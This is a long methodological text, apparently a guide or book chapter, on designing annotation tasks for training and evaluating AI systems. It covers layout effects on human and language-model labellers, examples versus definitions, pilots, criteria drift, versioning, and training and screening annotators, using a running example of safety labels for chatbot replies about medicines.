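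Without a tie option, annotators who see no difference between two replies have to guess, and two people guessing will agree only half the time. A reward model trained on one of those guesses will also learn to score the replies differently when their scores should be equal. *Thinking in Structures* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, lets annotators mark ties when ranking objects, to avoid this kind of ambiguity. But marking a tie is also an easy way to avoid thinking, so the designer should include a few pairs in which one reply is clearly better and check how often annotators call them equal.

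A "cannot tell" option raises a similar worry. Half the annotators in the 20-tweet study had a "don't know" option, but fewer than 3% of them chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This suggests that the option does little harm. The rate may differ in a medical task, because most people feel able to judge a rude tweet, but few know the safe dose of two medicines taken together. Eckman and colleagues describe another project in which annotators could mark labels as uncertain. Annotators did so more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also struggled with those kinds, so the uncertain labels contained useful information.

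For the medicines reply, "I don't know enough to judge" and "The reply is unclear" should be separate options, because an annotator who lacks knowledge needs help, while an unclear reply may be a fault in the chatbot. Both options should also be separate from the middle of the scale, which means the annotator has judged the reply moderately good or moderately safe.

### Layout effects in language models

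Kern and colleagues left open whether language models that label data are also sensitive to layout. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested this on the same 3,000 tweets with seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They kept the definitions the same and varied three things:

- **Questions:** The model answered about offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, or in one request with either question first.
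- **Batches:** It saw one tweet at a time or six together.
- **Confidence:** It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

These choices make 12 designs. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each of the two questions.

The models mostly repeated their own labels when the design stayed the same, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Random variation probably doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers compared designs using each model's most common label from three runs. Even GPT-5.4, one of the steadiest models, changed its offensive language label across designs on about 14% of tweets and its hate speech label on about 15%.

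The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of that range came from the choice of model, but the design mattered too. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labelled as offensive language by 5.9 percentage points on average. It raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so a developer can't apply one correction to all models. Showing tweets in batches also cut costs by about 76%, so many developers will be tempted to do it.

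Reiter and colleagues call the variation from the choice of design and model "instrument uncertainty". With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive tweets would be 1.5 percentage points. Including the variation between runs and designs raises it to 11.1 points, and also including the choice of model raises it to 12.8. Labelling more tweets with the same model and design wouldn't reduce the added uncertainty.

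Human annotators were less sensitive to the design than the models were. Across the five human layouts, the standard deviation of the label rate was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For the models, it was 4.6 and 5.1 across the six designs without confidence scores. But the two sets of designs differed, since the human annotators never saw six tweets at once.

Reiter and colleagues also report that asking both questions together lowered the rate of offensive-language labels among people by 6.0 points but raised it among models by 2.7. Here too the tasks differed. People ticked whichever labels applied, while the models had to answer each question explicitly, so the opposite effects may come from the answer format and not from a difference between people and models. Either way, a developer can't assume that a layout that works for people will also work for a model.

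The paper argues that confidence scores can't replace a comparison between designs. That is right for estimating overall rates, and the scores also depended on the design, since all seven models gave lower confidence scores when they labelled tweets in batches. But the scores helped identify unstable labels. When a randomly chosen tweet whose label changed across designs was compared with one whose label didn't, the model was less confident about the first 68% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the question. A developer could use low confidence to decide which labels a person should check.

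Reiter and colleagues did not include Claude or Gemini models in the study or train classifiers on the labels. They recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items when using a model to estimate how common something is.

### Default choices and a small test

The evidence is too thin to identify one best layout, but these defaults avoid the known problems at little cost:

1. Show one question at a time beside the full item. Keep the buttons in the same place and avoid scrolling, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists as a cause of fatigue.
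2. Ask for an explicit answer to each question instead of a list of boxes to tick.
3. Randomise which question comes first. If annotators answer one question for all the items before the next, give the second question to different people.
4. Give each annotator a separate random order of items. In comparisons, randomise which reply appears on the left.
5. Use yes/no answers for fixed rules, a short labelled scale when degree matters, and a choice between two with a tie option for preference labels. Add "cannot tell" wherever annotators may lack the knowledge to answer.
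6. Record the layout, the order and the time taken with every label.

The designer can then test a doubtful choice by randomly assigning annotators to two versions with the same replies. Suppose the aim is to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for offensive language, 51.6% against 59.0%. If all the labels were independent, each version would need about

7.84 × (0.516 × 0.484 + 0.590 × 0.410) / 0.074² ≈ 700 labels.

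But labels from the same person are not independent. In the 20-tweet study, Eckman and colleagues found that differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels. If each person labels 50 items, the required number of labels rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.03 = 2.47, to about 1,740 labels from 35 people per version. If each person labels 20, the factor is only 1.57, so about 1,100 labels from 55 people are enough. It's therefore more efficient to have more annotators label fewer items each.

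If the two versions produce different labels, the layout matters, but the difference alone doesn't show which version to use. For prescriptive labels, such as the safety of a medicines reply, a pharmacist can label a sample of the same replies. The designer can then keep the version in which annotators miss fewer dangers without raising many more false alarms. For descriptive labels, which may have no correct answer, the designer can use both versions in the full project and report how much the results differ.

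## Explaining labels with examples or with definitions

Once the questions and screens are ready, the designer has to explain what each label means. For "unsafe", they could write a definition, show annotators a few replies that a pharmacist has already labelled, or both. Experiments only partly support the common rule of thumb that people learn a label better from examples than from a definition. Examples usually help, especially those close to the boundary between two labels. But in the most direct comparison, a few words naming the type of case worked better than a picture of it.

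### Where the rule of thumb comes from

*Writing Annotation Instructions*, a short 1997 workshop paper by Wiebe, describes how two projects taught people to label text. The annotators were not experts, but they had good language skills and could pay close attention to detail. Their instructions contained representative examples rather than a formal set of rules, and annotators were to generalise from the examples to new cases using their intuition. Both projects achieved good agreement between annotators.

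This was practical experience, not an experiment, since Wiebe didn't report trying formal rules on the same tasks. The instructions also contained plenty of explanation. They pointed out where the task's definition was weak and suggested how to handle borderline cases, such as by asking which part of a word's meaning mattered most in its context. Annotators also tended to bring in related distinctions that the task didn't cover, so the instructions described a related task for contrast. For the medicines reply, a similar note could tell annotators to ignore readability when judging safety, because another question covers it.

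### Sorting by likeness

Examples might work because people often sort new things by how closely they resemble things they remember, even when they have a rule to follow. The psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested this in a 1991 experiment, which *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes in detail. Participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into "Builders" and "Diggers". An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a Digger if it didn't.

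After practising on eight animals, participants saw eight new ones. Each was identical to a practised animal except that it had gained or lost its spots, which sometimes changed the right answer. For example, an animal with six legs, spots and a round body is a Builder, but the same animal without spots is a Digger. Participants were slower or less accurate when a new animal resembled a practised animal from the other category, even though the rule alone always gave the right answer.

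In a doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, Allen found that people usually noticed such mistakes immediately, which suggests they were still using the rule as a check. Allen also asked participants who had been concentrating on accuracy why they had made errors, and fewer than half considered that likeness to earlier animals might be a cause. Annotators may therefore be unable to tell a designer that an example has misled them.

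But the effect depends on the material. Thibaut and Gelaes noticed that some animals in the original design were easier to classify for other reasons. For example, animals with all three features or none never had a twin in the other category. When they corrected for these differences, the effect of likeness disappeared in an experiment with 24 students. It returned in a second experiment, in which the new animals looked more like their practised twins. Allen found no effect when the animals appeared as written lists of features. It's unclear how strongly these results apply to chatbot replies, which are neither drawings nor lists of features.

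Practice may also make examples more important. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe evidence that people who see the same problems repeatedly stop working out the answers and start recalling them. An annotator who has labelled 500 replies about medicines may compare each new one with those they remember and rarely look at the guidelines. If so, annotators will learn from examples even if the designer provides none, and by providing some the designer can ensure that some of the cases they remember have the right label.

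Definitions can still help these annotators. Brooks and Hannah argue in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"* that everyday classification rules are usually too loose to define a category, and that much of their value comes from directing people's attention to the features worth learning. In their experiments, people relied more on features that looked familiar than on unfamiliar-looking ones that fitted the rule equally well. For the medicines reply, a definition could tell annotators to check the warnings, and examples could show them what an adequate warning looks like.

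### Five ways to explain what counts as a dog

Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, directly compared several kinds of explanation, using the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Workers might disagree on even this seemingly simple question if the image shows a wolf, a statue or a robot dog, and the right answer depends on what the images are for. Someone building a self-driving car might want to include every animal the car should avoid, while an online shop might be looking for toys.

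The researchers developed a three-stage workflow for finding such cases before labelling begins:

1. **Find:** Workers see the question and one ambiguous example. They search the web for another image whose answer is unclear, and give a short name to the type of case, such as "toy dog".
2. **Resolve:** The person who set the task picks the useful cases and marks each one yes or no.
3. **Label:** Other workers label the data, with those answers added to their instructions.

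Fifteen workers did the first stage without seeing what earlier workers had found, and another fifteen could see those findings. In the second group, 14 workers submitted a plausible ambiguous case, compared with nine in the first. But the second group found only five useful new types of case, compared with four in the first. Workers also found ambiguities that the researchers had missed. One submitted a Chihuahua as a "toy dog", which is a standard term for small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

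To test the third stage, the researchers used 40 images and three questions, about dogs, "fake dogs" and "toy dogs". Each question had two possible meanings, making six tasks. Workers saw only the question and any examples in their version of the instructions, so they had to infer the intended meaning. There were five versions: no examples, randomly chosen examples, borderline images, the names of borderline concepts (such as "inanimate objects: no"), or both the images and the names. Nine workers labelled each image in each version. The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the intended meaning.

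| Question, and what should count as yes | No examples | Random examples | Borderline images | Concepts in words | Images and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: dogs of all sizes | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals similar to dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: cartoons, toys, robots, statues and objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
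| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Average | 72.4 | 78.1 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

Random examples beat no examples in five of the six tasks, and borderline images beat random examples in five. Concepts described in words beat borderline images in all six. They also beat images and concepts combined in four, though by less than one percentage point on average.

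Each figure comes from about 360 labels, so a difference of four points between two versions in one task could easily be due to chance. Borderline images did better than random examples by more than four points in four tasks. Words did better than images in every task, but by more than four points in only one. Adding an image to the words made no clear difference.

Good examples mattered most when the intended meaning was unexpected. In two of the tasks, workers given random examples labelled only about 42% of ambiguous images correctly. Even a majority vote among nine workers was wrong, because most of them misunderstood the question in the same way.

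### Why words can work better than pictures

Removing the example image and keeping only its name did not make workers less accurate, so examples are not always the best way to explain a label. The results for different types of image suggest why accuracy didn't fall. They come from the task in which dogs and similar animals both counted as dogs.

| Type of image | Right answer | No examples | Borderline images | Concepts in words | Images and concepts |
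|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar animals | Yes | 37.0 | 44.4 | 74.1 | 48.1 |
| Robot dogs | No | 33.3 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
| Statues | No | 18.5 | 92.6 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Stuffed toys (not among the examples) | No | 22.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 |

For robots and statues, a picture was enough. Anyone who sees a robot dog marked "no" can guess that a dog has to be alive. But a picture of a wolf marked "yes" is harder to interpret. It could mean that foxes count too, that wolves count but foxes don't, or that whoever chose the picture mistook the wolf for a husky. From the words "similar animals", the worker knows how far to generalise. All of the words' advantage over images in this task came from similar animals. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that adding an image to the words can hurt because a particular image may represent the concept badly.

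The short concepts act as brief definitions, so this result counts against the rule that examples teach better than definitions. Unlike definitions that a designer writes before seeing any data, though, each one clarifies a boundary that someone found by looking for difficult cases. Without the Chihuahua, the researchers wouldn't have known that "toy dog" needed explaining. The experiment also didn't test a full written definition without examples, so it can't show whether a longer definition would have worked as well.

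The test may have favoured words in another way. The researchers set the tasks, sorted the test images into types and chose which cases to include in the instructions, so the names probably matched the test images more closely than they would in an ordinary project. The categories were also familiar. Most people know what a robot or a statue is, but fewer would agree on what "inadequate warning" means without seeing an example.

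Workers could apply the instructions to related cases. The instructions mentioned robot dogs but not stuffed toys, yet accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to between 89% and 100%. But on ambiguous images unlike any of the examples, accuracy was 89% without examples and between 76% and 80% with borderline images, concepts or both. This drop is based on few labels and may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check whether examples distract annotators from other kinds of problems.

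A precise definition also did better than examples in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022). Workers saw film reviews, each with the reviewer's verdict, and marked the words that supported it. Some had only a vague instruction to mark the important parts. Others had a vague instruction and four worked examples. Another group was given the definition that a word is important if removing it would make you less confident about the verdict.

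Agreement was highest among the workers who applied the removal test, and examples did not raise it. One set of four examples showed workers how to mark as few words as possible, but they still marked 36% of the words on average, compared with 32% for workers given the same instruction without examples and 21% for those who applied the removal test. The examples apparently didn't make the principle behind them clear. Another set, which showed longer phrases, led workers to mark more words (45%). Examples can therefore change what annotators do without making them more consistent. Most of the agreement results didn't hold for a second dataset of common-sense questions, where agreement was higher anyway, so a precise test may help most when annotators would otherwise have different ideas of what to mark.

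### What a definition says matters more than its length

The most detailed experiment on definitions is in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026). In it, 354 people in the United States each rated six news articles, from a pool of 300, for four kinds of bias (linguistic, gender, political and context). They used a scale from 1 to 6 and produced 8,496 usable ratings.

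For each kind of bias, the researchers took three concepts from earlier research and wrote a short and a long definition of each, making 24 definitions in all. The short definitions had one or two sentences and one example, while the long ones explained the concept further and had three examples. Each participant saw one definition of each kind of bias.

The three definitions of linguistic bias described quite different things. The first covered loaded words, such as writing that police "crushed a mob" instead of "dispersed a crowd". The second covered grammar that hides who did something, such as reporting that benefits "were cut" without naming the minister who cut them. The third covered demeaning labels for people, such as "junkies". The articles' average ratings were 3.77 under the first definition, 3.40 under the second and 2.97 under the third.

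Changing the concept also shifted ratings for the other three kinds of bias, though by less. Lengthening the definition detectably changed ratings only for linguistic bias, raising the average from 3.24 to 3.50. For every kind of bias except context, the choice of concept had the biggest effect on articles with middling ratings. A designer who changes the definition will therefore mostly change the labels of borderline items.

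Longer definitions didn't clearly improve agreement either. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 with long definitions and 0.35 with short ones, but the researchers could calculate it only for the 15% of article-definition pairs that more than one person had rated. The overall alpha was 0.39, with an uncertainty range of 0.34 to 0.44, so the gap may be due to chance. Participants also found all 24 definitions about equally clear, so asking annotators whether their definition made sense would not have revealed that two teams were measuring different things.

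More guidance can still help. Every definition in this experiment came with at least one example, and the longer versions explained the same idea again without settling any difficult cases. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, annotators with detailed guidelines reached a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.15 for those with a one-sentence definition. Wessel and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Ross and colleagues, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did not improve agreement. Together, the results suggest that extra text helps when it tells annotators how to decide cases they would otherwise label differently.

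The concept affected language models' ratings more than people's. The researchers gave the same articles and definitions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models. For linguistic bias, the largest gap between concepts was 1.1 to 1.5 points, compared with about 0.8 for people. The models' ratings also shifted more than people's in every other case except gender bias for one small model, which gave almost every article the lowest rating. Longer definitions had inconsistent effects, raising context bias ratings in one small model and lowering them in the other.

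The models' confidence scores hardly varied, so they did not show when a rating depended on the definition. Ratings from GPT-4o and Claude agreed much more closely with each other than with people's ratings. A designer who uses models as annotators should therefore try at least two definitions, as Wessel and colleagues recommend, and check the results against human labels.

### Deciding by precedent

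A designer can show annotators past decisions about items similar to the one they are labelling, instead of choosing a few examples in advance. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this method in *Case Law Grounding* and modelled it on the way courts use precedents. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit forums to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, from two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5.

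In one version, participants saw written rules, ticked those that applied and made a decision. In the other, software found the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one and showed them with their decisions. Participants marked each case as a precedent or not applicable. The decisions in the chosen precedents then determined the answer, even if the participant disagreed with it.

Answers based on the precedents were more accurate than answers based on written rules in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the decision or rating already on record for that community or group. When language models chose the precedents, the advantage in the same four groups was 20.8 to 32.9 points.

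Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own decision after they had read the cases. In those four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. Seeing 15 relevant examples and judging which ones applied helped these participants only when the chosen cases determined the answer. In the fifth group, a forum with unusually lenient moderators, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on the rules, while binding precedents made no significant difference. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from examples alone.

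Binding precedents may help for the same reason as the sub-questions described earlier. The annotator only has to decide whether a comment resembles an earlier one in the ways that matter, not whether it is acceptable. Precedents can also capture unwritten habits. In this experiment, they came from the same records as the right answers, so they contained information about each group's actual standards that the written rules lacked.

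This is useful when the aim is to reproduce a community's decisions. It is riskier for the medicines reply, because annotators who follow precedents can repeat any mistakes in the original labels. If early annotators overlooked missing warnings about kidney disease, later annotators would learn to overlook them too. A pharmacist would have to check the whole collection first. Reading 15 past replies for every new one would also take a long time.

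Teachers who mark essays sometimes combine a rubric, which lists criteria and describes levels of performance, with essays that someone has already marked. A 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby reported that rubrics can make marking more reliable. Ellison notes in *A Systematic Review of Rubric Types and Their Influence on Marking* that rubrics are especially good at establishing a shared standard when teachers combine them with marked examples. This supports giving labellers both definitions and examples, though marking an essay takes more training and more time per item than most labelling.

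### When annotators copy the examples

Examples can also make the data too uniform. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions for most of them. The instructions contained about eight examples on average. In a typical dataset, 73% of these examples followed the same word pattern, as did about 61% of the items that workers then wrote. For one set of questions about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 88% of the questions in the finished test.

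Some tasks naturally produce repetitive questions, so the researchers ran a small experiment to test whether the examples were responsible. Ten participants wrote questions for two of the tasks, following instructions with or without examples. In one task, 68% of the questions written with examples asked "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. In the other, 32% asked "what is the name" with examples and 8% without. Participants also used about twice as many different patterns when they had no examples.

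Repetitive data can make a model look better than it is. Across seven of the datasets, smaller models scored about 7% lower on test questions that didn't follow the pattern in the instructions, and larger models about 3% lower. Workers copied the pattern even when the instructions listed many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a varied pool of examples, showing each worker a different random selection from it, and checking for repeated patterns as the data comes in.

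These workers were writing new items, whereas annotators who only choose a label have no wording to copy. But many labelling tasks also ask for a correction, a reason or a better reply, and annotators could copy the examples' wording when they write these. They might also copy an unintended pattern in the example labels. If every unsafe example is short and every safe one is long, some annotators will learn to label short replies as unsafe.

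### Writing a definition and choosing examples

A label that could refer to several things needs a definition. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, give the example of "a good output from a chatbot", which is as vague as "Is this a good answer?" Adding an example might not help. In the media bias experiment, "police crushed a mob" illustrated loaded words, but "mob" is also a demeaning label for people, so without a definition annotators could have learned either concept from the sentence.

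Annotators also need a definition when the answer depends on something they can't see in an example, such as a dose limit on a reference sheet, or when outsiders must be able to check the standard. Examples probably help more when people can recognise a quality, such as a condescending tone, but struggle to define it in a sentence.

The designer can create borderline examples by taking a reply that just passes and changing one detail so that it just fails. Annotators who see both versions with their labels can tell which detail mattered, whereas two unrelated replies would also differ in length, tone and subject. To find the right details to change, the designer can use Pradhan and colleagues' workflow, asking annotators for replies that the definition doesn't settle and a pharmacist to decide how to label them.

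Each example needs a reason for its label, because the label alone doesn't show how far to generalise. The success of short concepts in the dog experiment suggests that a few words are enough. *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) tested a related method with eleven volunteers, who decided whether Instagram posts were paid advertising. Some saw key phrases and a brief explanation from ChatGPT beside each post. The explanations raised both agreement and accuracy, though seeing the same AI suggestions can inflate agreement, as noted earlier. A reason attached to an example in the instructions carries less of this risk, because it explains the standard without suggesting an answer for the current item.

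None of the experiments identifies a best number of examples. Wessel and colleagues found little difference between one and three examples of the same concept. In simulations by Chen and Zhang, accuracy levelled off at about three precedents for one group and five for another, but was still rising at ten for a third. It is reasonable to start with one pair of examples for each boundary that annotators are likely to get wrong. Each further example should cover a new boundary, since annotators can often apply what they have learned to similar cases.

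The examples should vary in length, tone and subject within each label so that they don't narrow what annotators notice or write. The designer can also rotate them, but with prescriptive labels every annotator should still see an example of every boundary. Otherwise some would learn where the line on missing warnings lies and others would have to guess. One way to cover every boundary is to write several versions of each pair, about different medicines, and rotate the versions.

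For the medicines reply, the designer could turn the five safety questions and the rule for combining them into this definition:

> Mark a reply **unsafe** if it contradicts the reference sheet about taking the two medicines together, gives a dose above the sheet's limit, or discourages the user from asking a pharmacist or doctor. Also mark it unsafe if it leaves out both a daily limit and a group who should ask a pharmacist first. Mark all other replies **safe**. Ignore tone, length and writing quality.

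Three borderline examples could go with it:

| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says that the medicines are safe together and lists everyone who should ask a pharmacist first, but gives no daily limit for one of them | Safe | One kind of omission is not enough |
| The same reply, but without the warning for people with kidney disease | Unsafe | A limit and a group are both missing |
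| Gives both daily limits and every warning in a friendly tone, then tells the user not to bother their doctor | Unsafe | Discouraging advice is enough by itself |

The first two replies differ only in one warning. The third looks more thorough than the first but gets the opposite label, which should discourage annotators from treating thoroughness as a sign of safety.

To check for the effect that Allen and Brooks described, the designer can plant a few replies that closely resemble the first example but recommend an overdose. If annotators miss the overdose more often in these than in replies that don't resemble any example, they are probably matching replies to the example instead of applying the definition. The designer could then replace that example with its short reason, "one kind of omission is not enough", and see whether annotators catch more overdoses.

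## Piloting, revising and documenting the instructions

The definition and borderline examples for the medicines questionnaire are still a first draft. The designer knows what "leaves out the daily limit" means, so they may not notice that the phrase is unclear. A pilot, in which a few people label a small sample before the main project starts, shows where others read the instructions differently.

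### Running a pilot

Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, describe the procedure that their French research unit uses for texts such as news reports of animal disease. At least two experts independently label 40 to 50 texts using draft guidelines. They calculate their agreement, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and label again. With a few additions, the procedure for the medicines replies would be:

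1. The designer labels about 50 replies alone, noting every hesitation and every case where their own rule gives an answer they dislike.
2. Two or more other people label the same replies without seeing anyone else's answers. They write a short reason whenever they are unsure.
3. The designer calculates agreement before anyone discusses the replies.
4. Everyone goes through the disagreements together and records a cause for each.
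5. The designer changes the instructions.
6. Annotators label a fresh sample using the new version.

The sample in step 6 has to be new because people who have just discussed 50 replies will remember the answers. Some of the annotators should also be new, since the others will remember explanations that were never added to the guidelines. By the last round, the pilot should use the kind of people who will do the main labelling. Two pharmacists, for example, might agree only because they share knowledge that the instructions leave out.

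*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a template for documenting crowdsourced datasets, illustrates a similar process with an imaginary project on toxic tweets. Each researcher first labels 50 tweets. The team then runs several small pilots with slightly different wording and keeps the version that causes the least reported confusion. But reported confusion is a weak test by itself, because participants in the media bias experiment found very different definitions to be about equally clear.

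### Finding the cause of each disagreement

A disagreement can have at least four causes, and only some of them call for a new rule.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Each person can point to a reading of the instructions that supports their answer | Does "two tablets every six hours" count as a daily limit? | Decide, and add the decision to the instructions |
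| Hard item | Both read the rule the same way, but the reply is ambiguous | "Stick to the usual dose", without saying of which medicine | Give more context, allow "cannot tell" or ask a pharmacist |
| Slip | One person rereads the reply and changes their answer at once | A warning in the last line that one person missed | Leave the rule alone, but check the layout if slips are common |
| Real difference of view | Both understand the other's reasoning and still disagree | Does "you probably needn't see a doctor" discourage the user from asking one? | For prescriptive labels, whoever sets the standard decides. For descriptive labels, keep both answers |

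A designer who blames every disagreement on an unclear rule will end up with long guidelines that don't prevent slips. Discussion can also hide the cause of a disagreement if one person gives way to a more confident colleague, so it helps to have the written reasons from step 2.

The designer should also look at replies that the annotators all labelled the same way but the designer labelled differently. These may show that the annotators read a rule in a way the designer didn't intend, a problem that doesn't lower the agreement between annotators.

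### When to stop

Boudoua and colleagues say that two rounds are usually enough. They describe a kappa of 0.6 as acceptable but generally recommend at least 0.8. A pilot of 50 items can't measure kappa precisely enough to apply such a threshold strictly. If yes and no labels are equally common and two annotators reach a kappa of 0.8 on 50 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.97.

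It is more useful to stop when no disagreements in a fresh sample come from an unclear rule. The remaining disagreements should come from slips, hard items or differences of view that the project team has decided how to handle.

Some problems will be too rare for the pilot to reveal. An ambiguity that affects 2% of replies has a 36% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 50, but would affect about 200 replies in a dataset of 10,000. The designer can add rare but dangerous cases to the pilot, and give annotators a way to report unclear cases during the main project.

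### When the designer's own standard changes

Designers also change their minds about what they want as they look at more items. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine people who had built products on language models use a tool for writing automatic checks. Participants gave a thumbs up or down to a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

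Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a rule that every item the model picked out should be a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should include a company that appeared only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

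The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to do some grading to discover what their criteria were. The two who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, and one of the others said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. This is a good reason for the designer to label a sample before anyone else does.

Drift can reflect learning, but it can also lower the standard to suit a bad system. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how much was real drift and how much was a response to those particular outputs. If half of a chatbot's replies leave out the daily limit, a designer may start to see the omission as normal and relax the rule, which would then let the same omission pass in a better chatbot's replies.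 One safeguard is to ask a pharmacist who hasn't seen the replies whether the change makes sense.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle completely with more time, because the criteria depend partly on the outputs, and a new model may fail in new ways. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show how quickly drift slows down.

### Version numbers and relabelling

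One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Such a label reflects a standard the person no longer holds. It's better to change the rule openly, number and date the new version of the instructions, note the reason for the change, and store the version number with every label.

The designer can then work out which labels a change affects. Suppose the pharmacist decides that leaving out the daily limit is enough to make a reply unsafe. If the project has stored the answers to the five safety sub-questions, the designer can recalculate every verdict without any relabelling.

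Changing the meaning of a sub-question takes more work. Suppose a reply must now give the limit in tablets, because users misread milligrams. Replies with no limit still fail, so annotators only need to recheck those that gave one. If 1,400 of 2,000 replies gave a limit, and each reply takes a minute to read plus 15 seconds per question, one annotator could recheck them in about 29 hours. Answering all five questions again for every reply would take 75 hours.

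Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, changed their labelling scheme while their annotators were labelling 164 research papers, so at least two people re-examined every label. The average rate of unanimous agreement rose from 67% to 85%, but this doesn't show how much the new scheme helped, because unanimity required five people to agree in the first round and as few as two in the second. The second-round reviewers had also seen a summary of the earlier labels. Hiding those labels would make relabelling a better test of the new scheme.

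### Sprout: using disputed items twice

Sorting disagreements takes time, and annotators can do some of it themselves. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018), in *Sprout*, built a tool that turns disputed items into either revisions or training material. It builds on the idea of having workers find borderline examples, and works in five steps:

1. Workers label a small part of the data using the current instructions.
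2. The tool selects items that seem confusing, for instance because workers disagreed.
3. Other workers decide whether each of these items has more than one correct answer under the instructions.
4. If it does, the worker proposes a rule to settle it, such as how to label "a toy bird". If it doesn't, the worker writes a test question with the right answer and an explanation.
5. The tool groups the proposals and shows the designer the most common sources of confusion first. The designer revises the instructions and picks test questions for training new workers.

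Both options in step 4 take about the same effort, so workers have little reason to answer step 3 dishonestly. If several workers say an item is clear but give conflicting answers, Sprout treats it as ambiguous, because the workers have probably interpreted the instructions differently.

In one study, 11 students used Sprout for one task and sorted the items themselves for another. The tasks were to identify images of cars and to identify websites about travel. Most preferred Sprout, but about half said they would use both methods in future. One wanted to explore the items alone first, so that workers' answers wouldn't influence her idea of the task.

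The evidence that Sprout improved the instructions is weak. Two experts who didn't know which method each student had used rated the Sprout instructions higher for the car task (4.0 against 2.8 out of 5 from one expert, and 3.2 against 2.0 from the other). Differences this large could easily occur by chance in such a small study (p = 0.11), and the ratings for the travel task didn't differ. Bragg and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the instructions led to more accurate labels, because each student had defined the task differently.

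### Training and qualification tests

Sprout's test questions feed into a method called Gated Instruction. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, developed it for labelling sentences about where people were born, lived and died. It has three stages:

- **Tutorial:** Workers label practice sentences and get immediate feedback. They can't continue until they have corrected every mistake.
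- **Screening:** Workers answer five questions with known answers and see the right answer when they make a mistake. Those who get most of them wrong can't go on.
- **Continued checks:** Further questions with known answers appear among the real ones, without feedback and less and less often. Workers have to get at least 80% of the last ten right to stay.

The tutorial taught rules that workers might not guess. For example, a sentence that says someone works in a city doesn't count as evidence that they live there.

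Liu and colleagues used the method to relabel sentences from an earlier crowdsourcing project, then checked 200 random examples themselves. Precision (the share of marked relations that were correct) was 0.77, compared with 0.50 in the earlier project, and recall (the share of true relations that workers marked) was 0.78, compared with 0.70. A system trained partly on the new labels also did better than one trained partly on the old ones.

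The earlier project also had hidden questions with known answers, and it took a majority vote among five workers, so those precautions weren't enough. But Gated Instruction changed the teaching, screening and performance feedback together, so the comparison can't show which helped most. The continued checks are probably important, because someone who guesses on yes/no questions has a 50% chance of getting at least three of five right, but only about a 5% chance of getting at least eight of ten.

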